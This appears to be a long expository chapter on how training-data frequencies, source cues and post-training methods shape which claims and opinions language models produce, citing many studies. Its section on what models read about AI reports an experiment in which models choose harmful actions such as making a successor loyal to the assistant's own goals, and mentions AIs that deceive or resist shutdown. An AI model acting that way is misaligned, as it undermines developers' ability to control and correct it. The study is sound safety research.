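Every player finds the best move in two positions out of three. A model that matches frequencies gives the best move a probability of two thirds in each position, so at temperature 1 it plays as well as they do. Greedy decoding always picks the more common move and gets all three positions right.

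Zhang and colleagues prove that the temperature must be lowered for the model to outperform the best player it learned from, at least when all the players face the same positions equally often. At the original temperature, a model that has learned the move frequencies exactly plays as if one of the players were picked at random for each move. Its expected result is therefore the average of the players' results, which cannot be higher than the best player's.

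The table is a favourable case, because the blunders never coincide. If each player independently found the best move with a probability of two thirds, and every position had a single tempting blunder, at least two of the three would be right with probability

(2/3)^3 + 3 × (2/3)^2 × (1/3) = 20/27,

or 74%. This is still better than 67%, and the advantage grows with more players.

The model loses the advantage when the players make the same errors. If all three players blunder in position 3 and find the best move in the other two, the model learns only the blunder in position 3 and gets two positions right at any temperature, as each player does. If two of the three make the same mistake in a position, lowering the temperature makes the model worse there. It finds the best move a third of the time at temperature 1, but never with greedy decoding.

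The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players make less varied choices, and they found that moves in common positions did vary less in that set of games. The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison involves only three models, and the sets of games differ in other ways.

For the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the explanation, since weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

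Counting votes cannot be the whole explanation, however. After about move 16, most middlegame positions occur only once in the data, so there is no majority to follow. To benefit from a vote in a new position, the model must have learned which positions are alike and what players tend to do in them. That is a form of generalization, but Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors this way is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. A model can therefore outperform all its sources without working out anything that none of them knew.

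The same effect appears in Krestnikov's experiments. With greedy decoding, models with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent errors. Krestnikov points out that part of this gap may arise because random errors split probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can rank first without having become more probable.

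Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on factual claims in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They invented a large set of facts and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about them. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and replaced the rest with random errors of the same type, such as the wrong country for a birthplace. They trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs of 100 such experts. With greedy decoding, it answered more than 80% of questions about the facts correctly, but at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The correct answer could be the most common one without being in the majority, because the false claims were spread over many different answers.

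Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, so a majority vote among them may be wrong. A model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. In another experiment, simulated experts mostly wrote about their own subjects, and the model reached high accuracy even though each expert knew only a small part of the facts. A claim's influence on the model depends on how many passages state it, not how many people wrote them. If one doctor writes a hundred accurate passages about a drug and fifty other people each repeat the same myth once, the accurate claim is twice as common in the training text.

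## How cues about the source decide which version a model gives

A passage usually contains signs of where it comes from, which a simple count of passages ignores. Two contradictory claims can each be a good prediction in its own kind of document, so a model can learn both without learning which is true. Which claim it gives then depends on the prompt.

An encyclopedia entry about the 1969 Moon landing might begin "Apollo 11 was the American spaceflight that", and a likely continuation is "first landed people on the Moon". A post on a conspiracy forum might begin "Still think they went to the Moon? Watch the flag. NASA". Here "filmed it in a studio" is a good prediction, even for a model whose training text mostly describes the landing as real.

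If the prompt affects the answer only by suggesting a kind of source, then

P(answer | prompt) = sum over sources of P(source | prompt) × P(answer | source).

Suppose there are only two kinds of source, encyclopedia entries and conspiracy posts, and that 99% of the entries but only 10% of the posts describe the landing as real. Suppose also that 70% of the documents containing the bare question are encyclopedia entries.

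| Prompt | Probability of an encyclopedic source | Probability of the answer "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an encyclopedia entry | 98% | 97% |
| Bare question | 70% | 72% |
| Start of a forum post | 5% | 14% |

### Models as simulators of authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicts text partly by inferring what the text's author believes and wants. To illustrate, Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed a set of statements A, a third believed a different set B, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Nothing in the articles identified their authors.

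Andreas trained a small network on these articles and had it write new ones without a prompt. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author and 36% only a mixed author, close to the shares in the training text. A simple classifier identified the author type from the network's activity at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for A articles, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

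The simulator account predicts that a model given no cue about the source will write as one type of author throughout a sample, with each type's probability roughly proportional to how much of the training text such authors wrote. Each sample would therefore be internally consistent, and many samples together would match the frequencies in the training text. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about a disputed statement.

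*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adds that a model chooses an author gradually. Its example is the game of 20 questions, in which a chatbot has to think of an object and answer yes or no. If the player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start. In the same way, a model keeps many possible characters open, and each new piece of text rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues therefore say that a base model has no "true authentic voice".

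The opening words of a model's answer can therefore act as a cue. If a reply about the Moon happens to begin with "NASA has never explained", the model becomes more likely to continue with the conspiracy version.

Some evidence for this account comes from real text. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. But real models infer the author less reliably than the toy network did. Given a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, a version of GPT-3 added that she had always made it for them, a contradiction no coherent author would write.

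The account also applies most directly to base models. Post-training gives a chatbot a default character, the helpful assistant, which acts as a cue even when the question contains none.

### Whether truthful sources form a group

A model that infers what kind of author wrote the text it is continuing could also infer how truthful that author is. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models use this inference to separate true from false claims without anyone labelling them. Sources that are mostly right, such as the BBC and the New York Times, share a formal style and many factual claims. A model could use these features to group such sources into what the researchers call a persona, and treat truthfulness as a property of that persona.

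They tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe that read the model's activity after the question, but before any answer, could predict whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy. Always predicting a false answer would already be right about 61% of the time, since Alpaca answered only about 39% of a sample of these questions truthfully.

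In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, although the facts used in training, such as that blood type does not affect personality, gave no information about test topics such as the climate. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. A general switch between truthful and untruthful personas would explain both changes, but so might a simpler habit of answering "no" more or less often. As the researchers acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions presuppose something false, and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

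To control what the model read, the researchers also trained a small transformer on arithmetic from reliable and unreliable speakers. Each line named a speaker and gave an equation with an invented operator. Every operator had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a reliable speaker would usually write 5 for the numbers 3 and 2, while an unreliable speaker would usually write 1.

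Three speakers used all four operators in the training text, and four others used only three. The experiment tested which meaning the model would predict these four speakers would give the missing operator. When two of the three fully observed speakers were always reliable and the third was always unreliable, the model predicted that a speaker who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth, and that one who had been wrong about three would be wrong again. In a second version, each fully observed speaker was right about only two operators, with little overlap. The model then predicted that even the most reliable of the four speakers would be wrong about the missing operator, because the most similar fully observed speaker had been wrong about it.

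Because the true meaning was chosen at random, the network could not have recognized truth itself. It learned that speakers who agree on some things also agree on others, a pattern that holds equally well for a group with shared false beliefs. The persona account can explain how a model groups its sources, but not how it could identify which group is right. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the groups reflect truth or only the surface features of truthful text.

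They also found that probes could read both the true and the false answer from the network's activity just before it answered, whichever speaker the line named. The network apparently computed both and then selected one based on the speaker. This fits the experiment with conflicting biographies, in which models stored both versions and could switch between them.

### The preference for formal text

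Cues in the training text can also affect which claim a model learns better, and so which one it gives when the prompt contains no cue. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* by writing two conflicting sets of facts, such as birth date and university, about each of 1,000 invented people. Each set was in a different style. One might read like a newspaper report and the other begin "Once upon a time". They trained Llama 2 7B on these texts, with both versions equally common, and then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of each version. A model with no preference would favour each style in 50% of cases.

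| Styles compared | Cases in which the first style's version was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for formal text is modest but consistent. It was just as strong when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so it can't come from a match between the newspaper style and the test sentences. Two Chinese models had similar preferences in Chinese. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% in the model with 6.9 billion weights.

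Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it agrees more often with the rest of their training text. To test this, they created a preference for one group of invented newspapers, A, over another, B. They began some biographies with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from one of the groups. For some people, they added biographies with no named source, most of which supported the group A version. For the people used in the test, they supplied only one biography from each group, so no other text favoured either version.

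When the added biographies supported the two groups equally, the model favoured neither group's claims about the test people. When they supported group A by nine to one, it favoured group A's claims. This also happened when the two sources had the same name and differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The model had learned which source usually agreed with other texts, and it applied this to claims that no other text could confirm.

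The researchers then used the same method to change the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the additional biographies agreed equally often with both styles, and reversed when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten. So it doesn't depend on formality as such. It is less certain whether the preference arose in the same way during pretraining, since all these experiments gave a finished model a little extra training.

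The preference may not carry over to documents in a prompt either. Liu and Roth (2025) report in *Conflicts in Texts* that Wan and colleagues found that models choosing between web pages on a controversial question mostly went by how relevant each page was. The models often disregarded scientific references and a neutral tone.

### Learning which sources to rely on

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked sources with tags made of random letters instead of differences in style. Some lines of training text were definitions, which contained a tag, an alias and a famous person's name, such as "xyz" and Cleopatra. Other lines contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (queen). Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other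 tag never did.

After training Pythia 2.8B on this text, the researchers trained it further on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without including any questions. The model later answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had the reliable tag, though nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The effect was small but statistically clear. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size.

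The model could also rely too much on a tag. In one variant, the tags correctly showed which definitions were right for 95% of the people in the first stage. For the other 5%, the reliable tag was on the wrong definition, and the model was also given answers that contradicted that definition. Despite this direct evidence, wrong definitions with the reliable tag influenced the model more than correct ones with the unreliable tag.

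Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a full explanation. The more likely one is that the reliable claims affected the weights in a more useful way from the start. Before the second stage, the weight changes that the model would make for a definition with the reliable tag were already more similar in direction to those for the matching questions. The model could instead store the tag with each claim and check it before answering, but the researchers' probes could not detect which tag an alias had come with. It is also unclear why, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one.

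Ordinary pretraining text has no such tags, but developers can add labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that places the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% has no labels, because models trained only on labelled text do worse when the labels are missing. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model given the full web address of each document did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Labels for a document's topic or educational quality did not speed up training.

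Training with source labels can also make a model perform worse on prompts without a cue. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) finds that a model trained with labels is worse at inferring the source from the text alone. This matters little if the prompt is long enough to make the source obvious, but a short question may not contain enough information.

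### Whether following these cues is weighing evidence

Someone who weighs testimony trusts a newspaper more than a stranger. They also count ten copies of one report as a single report, and if a source is always wrong, they treat its claims as evidence for the opposite. Several recent experiments put the sources into the prompt to test whether language models do the same.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and products. The models usually favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the same table appeared twice from the same social media user, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The effect was about the same when the two copies came from different users. When the researchers named both users above a single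 copy, the models still favoured the government's table. The models were therefore responding to the repeated text rather than the number of users behind it. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough.

People make this mistake too. Repetition makes a statement seem more accurate, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and this effect can outweigh the credibility of the source. But the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, so the experiment may underestimate what they can do.

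Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, studied small models that wrote out their reasoning. They added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions and measured how much the probability of B changed. They also stated how reliable the source was, so that they could compare the change with the one Bayes' rule predicts.

Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise names one of the three wrong options at random. If B is correct, the source names it with probability r. If another option is correct, it names B with probability (1 - r) / 3. The hint should therefore multiply the odds of B by

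3r / (1 - r).

This is 57 for a source that is right 95% of the time, 1 for a source that guesses, and 0 for a source that is always wrong. A hint from a source that is always wrong should therefore rule B out.

Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B instead moved towards the hint on average, even when the prompt stated that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the hint's effect on the odds by about 360, but it multiplied the effect by about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A hint from the dog typically made the suggested answer's odds at least seven times as high, and in one chain of thought Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" typically made the odds about one and a half times as high.

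The models responded more to a professor than to a dog, and least to the malicious actor. This order was right, but the differences were far too small. Guo and colleagues suggest that post-training may have rewarded agreement with hints in general. When they rewarded a small network equally for following an informative source and a useless one, it learned to follow both. The language models they tested had only 2 to 4 billion weights, and they don't know whether much larger ones behave the same way.

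In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including larger ones up to GPT-5. They asked questions with a numerical answer, attributed a different number to a real news site and asked again. The models changed their answers by nearly the same amount for reliable and unreliable sites. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, which may just mean they knew more of the answers. They were no better at distinguishing between sources.

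These results suggest that following source cues is mostly another learned pattern. This pattern is useful because edited text is right more often than forum posts. But training teaches a model to favour sources that agree with the rest of its training text, even when that text contains the same error. The old biology textbooks that gave the human chromosome count as 48 were formal and well spelled, so a preference for such text would have made a model more likely to repeat their mistake.

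Reasoning models come closer to weighing evidence. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models two documents with conflicting figures about an invented subject, one written in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the other in the style of fan fiction. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopedia's figure in 24% of cases, while the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini failed in less than 3%. Ahdritz and Kleiman think writing out a judgement of each source helps a model act on it.

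The same models could rank two sources correctly, but they did much worse at rejecting the fan fiction when it was the only source with an answer. They were told to reply "I don't know" without a trustworthy source, yet o3 repeated the story's figure 99.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71% of the time. In a related task, Gemini wrote in its chain of thought that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and then included a grant programme from the story in its summary.

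Models may also be able to learn from a source's record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted how much they relied on other participants after seeing those participants' past interactions. But recent models still tend to overlook disagreement between sources. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages that disagreed about controversial questions. About half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others, and asking for a balanced answer made little difference. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may handle conflicting sources better.

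## Which opinions dominate when one is more common

A prompt can elicit a minority view, but people also ask about politics or religion without hinting at any source. In the algebra experiments, correct solutions drew the model away from the majority, but many political and religious questions have no correct answer that could do the same. A model might then express each opinion about as often as it appears in the training text, or express the majority opinion even more often than that.

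### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

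The researchers put half of the questions into the training text, each in 25 different wordings. For each pair of groups, they made eleven versions of this text, with the same questions and the same number of examples. The share of examples in which the first group's answer followed the question ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions, in steps of 10 percentage points. In the other examples, the second group's answer followed the question.

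They trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with three common methods of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict a given answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates eight answers to a question, and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. Here, answers were rewarded for matching a target, which the program drew from the mixture each time. All the models began with supervised fine-tuning. Some stopped there, and others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The last stage used the mixture under test, and any earlier stages used an even mixture.

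Liu and colleagues measured a model's leaning by

agreement = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group.

When group 1 has the majority of the training examples, the amplification score is

amplification = agreement - mixture proportion,

and when group 1 is in the minority, the subtraction goes the other way round. Suppose that 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer, and that the trained model answers 100 questions with 81 Democratic answers, 9 Republican ones and 10 that match neither group. Its agreement is 81/90, or 0.9, and its amplification is 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2. A score of zero means that the model's answers reflect the mixture exactly.

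The table gives the amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. A model that always gave the majority answer would score 25, and one that split its answers evenly regardless of its training text would score -25.

| Post-training | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.4 | -5.0 |
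| Supervised, then DPO | 16.5 | -6.6 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 8.9 | -7.7 |
| Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | -10.3 |
| Supervised, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | -8.8 |

On the questions covered in training, every method exaggerated the majority on average, and the two that ended in GRPO did so least. Only one of the 45 combinations of model, method and pair of groups had a negative score. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed in general training text and when they started from models that had already been post-trained.

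As the Democratic share of the training text rose from 30% to 70%, the models also gave more Democratic answers to the other questions, which they had never seen, but the change was smaller and levelled off outside that range. The models' negative scores on those questions therefore do not mean that they had no preference. The models had evidently learned that certain opinions go together, much as the small network in an earlier experiment learned which speakers agree with one another.

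### How much of the amplification comes from training

Liu and colleagues recorded each model's most probable answer, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. Even a model that had learned a 70% mixture perfectly would therefore have an amplification score of 0.3, so a positive score alone doesn't show that training exaggerated the majority.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification fell for all five methods, most of all for supervised fine-tuning alone, but it did not disappear. They conclude that it does not come from counting only the top answer. However, their second measure compares the model with the way each group's members actually answered, and this can also make frequency matching look like amplification. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes to a question, and a model trained on a 70% mixture says yes with probability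 0.7. The model is 0.1 away from the Democrats and 0.3 away from the Republicans, who are 0.2 apart. The measure gives

1/2 + (0.3 - 0.1) / (2 × 0.2) = 1,

which is complete agreement with the Democrats, although the model has only reproduced its training text. The researchers note that the two parties' answers were similar on many of their questions.

The models' confidence is better evidence. Liu and colleagues scored it from 0, when all the options are equally probable, to 1, when one option has all the probability. After training on an even mixture, a model that matched frequencies would split its probability evenly between two answers, so its confidence could not exceed 0.57 on questions with at most five options. Models with only supervised fine-tuning scored below 0.25, which is compatible with frequency matching. The three methods that included DPO produced scores from about 0.7 to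 over 0.9. DPO therefore made models concentrate their probability on one answer, even when their training text was evenly divided.

This also changes what the low amplification of DPO followed by GRPO means. These models gave confident answers at every mixture, and only the share of questions answered each way reflected the mixture. With a 70% Democratic mixture, such a model, if asked each question many times, would nearly always give the Democratic answer on roughly three quarters of the questions and the Republican answer on the rest.

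GRPO amplified least, which is surprising because its reward favours the majority. At a 70% mixture, a model that always gives the majority answer matches the target 70% of the time, while a model that gives it 70% of the time matches only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO had little effect because it learns from differences in reward among the eight answers, and there is little to learn when most of them are the same. If so, longer training on more varied answers might produce more amplification.

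Amplification mostly disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the training examples for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, arguing for whichever answer the example contained. The trained models agreed with the majority view about as often as it appeared in the training mixture, and less often than that after the two methods that ended in DPO. This may be because the majority view's probability splits between many possible opening sentences, as it did between "48" and "forty-eight". But once a model had written its reasoning, it was almost certain of its answer, so reasoning did not lead it to treat both sides of a question equally.

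A leaning can also spread through text that states no opinion. Liu and colleagues took models with opposite leanings and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models leaned towards the same group as their teachers. Counting the opinions in a corpus may therefore miss some of its influence if models wrote part of it.

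### Political opinions in real training text

Such counts are still the main evidence about ordinary corpora, where nobody has controlled the mixture. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six collections and used two language models to classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

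| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci, demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
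| Dolci, preferences | DPO for OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents were more common everywhere, and the imbalance was largest in the text for post-training, although less of that text was political.

The ratios depend on how well the classifier worked. On news articles that people had labelled, it recognized 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may have missed a larger share of left-leaning documents. But errors on neutral documents matter more in a real corpus, where about 94% are neutral. If the classifier mistook 2% of these for left-leaning ones, the mistakes would make up about half of the left-leaning documents it found in Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues also compared articles from news sites with a known leaning, and again found more from left-leaning sites in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. It is therefore fairly certain that these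 corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, but less certain how much more.

They then compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. For the text, they calculated

stance = (documents in favour - documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against),

so 600 documents in favour and 400 against give 0.2. For the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each from variously worded prompts. Across seven pairings of a model with its training text, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88. It was highest, at 0.96, for OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia often failed to give a valid answer.

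Each correlation is calculated from only eight data points, one per issue. For Falcon 2, the correlation was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The issues are also not independent, since writers who support more social welfare tend to support environmental protection, so the effective sample size is smaller than eight.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that even a very high correlation would not establish what caused a model's stances. The stances of the four pretraining collections correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match another model's corpus nearly as well as its own. The models might also have learned their leaning from a small part of the corpus, such as its formal text, or from documents the classifier labeled neutral. To find the cause, researchers would have to change the political text and retrain the model. Liu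 and colleagues did this for post-training, but their text was almost entirely survey questions.

A correlation also can't show whether a model exaggerates. If a corpus has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model has stances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's stances are three times as strong.

### How people's ratings narrow a model's answers

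In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model is then trained to earn a high reward, with a penalty for changing too much. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* why this favours majorities. If 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A earns a slightly higher reward, so without the penalty the model would maximise its reward by always giving A.

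The penalty softens this effect. If the reward model represents the raters exactly, the ideal result of training is

new odds of A = old odds of A × (odds that a rater prefers A)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with even odds and β is 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used for DPO, which has the same ideal result. A 51% preference among raters becomes a 60% probability of A, and a 70% preference becomes more than 99.9%. Real training usually stops before it reaches this point, but the majority is still what it moves towards.

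Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They show that a different penalty, one that rewards varied answers, would make the ideal result match the raters' preferences. In tests on two small models, this penalty reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. This kind of amplification therefore comes from the training objective, not the raters' opinions.

The raters contribute a bias of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people systematically prefer familiar text, and that even a perfect reward model would pass this preference on. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to choose the answer that a base model finds more probable, even between answers that are equally correct. By the formula above, a small bias is enough. If a base model gives a common answer 70% of the time, and 55%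 of raters prefer it just because it sounds familiar, its odds become

(70 / 30) × (55 / 45)^10 = 17.4,

which is a probability of about 95%.

Language models that rate answers in place of people show a similar preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models that seem to favor their own writing actually favor any text they can easily predict.

### Where the variety goes

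*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety OLMo 3 models with 7 billion weights lost at each stage of post-training. It calculated how much 16 answers to each prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

| Version of OLMo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
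|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which writes out its reasoning | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | - | - | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while training on examples written by only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both the choice of training text and the method matter. Stopping the Think version from writing out its reasoning did not restore the variety.

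Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On a set of Python problems, 38% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, but on instruction-following tests 83% remained. Less variety could also come with better writing. A language model comparing stories picked those from the Think and Instruct versions over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

On contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety, yet its answers to the same question still tended to contradict one another, unlike the Instruct model's. Similarly worded answers can therefore express different opinions, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected several views or just inconsistency.

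Different models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. They measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers by the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average similarity between answers by different models was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

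Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better comparison, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format and so look similar even when their ideas differ. In their own sample, pairs of answers with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs of the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer's team tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time still involved a river, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

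Neither study compares the models with people, who may also think of rivers first. The results also can't show amplification as Liu and colleagues define it, because that would require knowing how often the training text compares time to a river.

A pattern may not even come from a majority. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story featuring a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training text of one open model. A small amount of text used late in training can evidently determine what a model writes by default.

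### What models read about AI

Text about AI is a special case, because a model may apply it to itself. Novels, films and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose the same behaviour. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most of the documents about AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1% of artificial documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one version's training text and well in the other's.

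The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

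| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The versions differed only in their text about AI, so this result is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. The model also improved on the second set of questions, which shows that it had not simply memorized the right choices.

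However, the number of documents alone does not explain these results. The filter removed about 46 billion tokens of ordinary text, while the good examples added only about 5 billion, roughly a tenth of all the text about AI. Yet the good examples reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9%. This is probably because every artificial document addresses what an assistant should do in such a situation, while most ordinary text about AI does not. The effect may therefore depend on the examples' share of the text relevant to the question, as it did with the passages about the number of human chromosomes. It is less clear why the same amount of bad examples had so little effect.

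The timing mattered too. After post-training, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time when the good examples appeared only in the last 1% of the base model's training, and 13.2% of the time when they appeared throughout.

Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in a real situation, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that developers now use. The experiment shows that pretraining text can shape a small model's choices, but not how strongly it affects the latest assistants.

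### When later training reverses the majority

Post-training can overturn a model's earlier preference, but some methods do this much more easily than others. Liu and colleagues took eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% and retrained each one on every mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning almost completely erased the old preference. Every model became neutral at a mixture somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic, and a larger majority for the opposing side reversed its earlier leaning.

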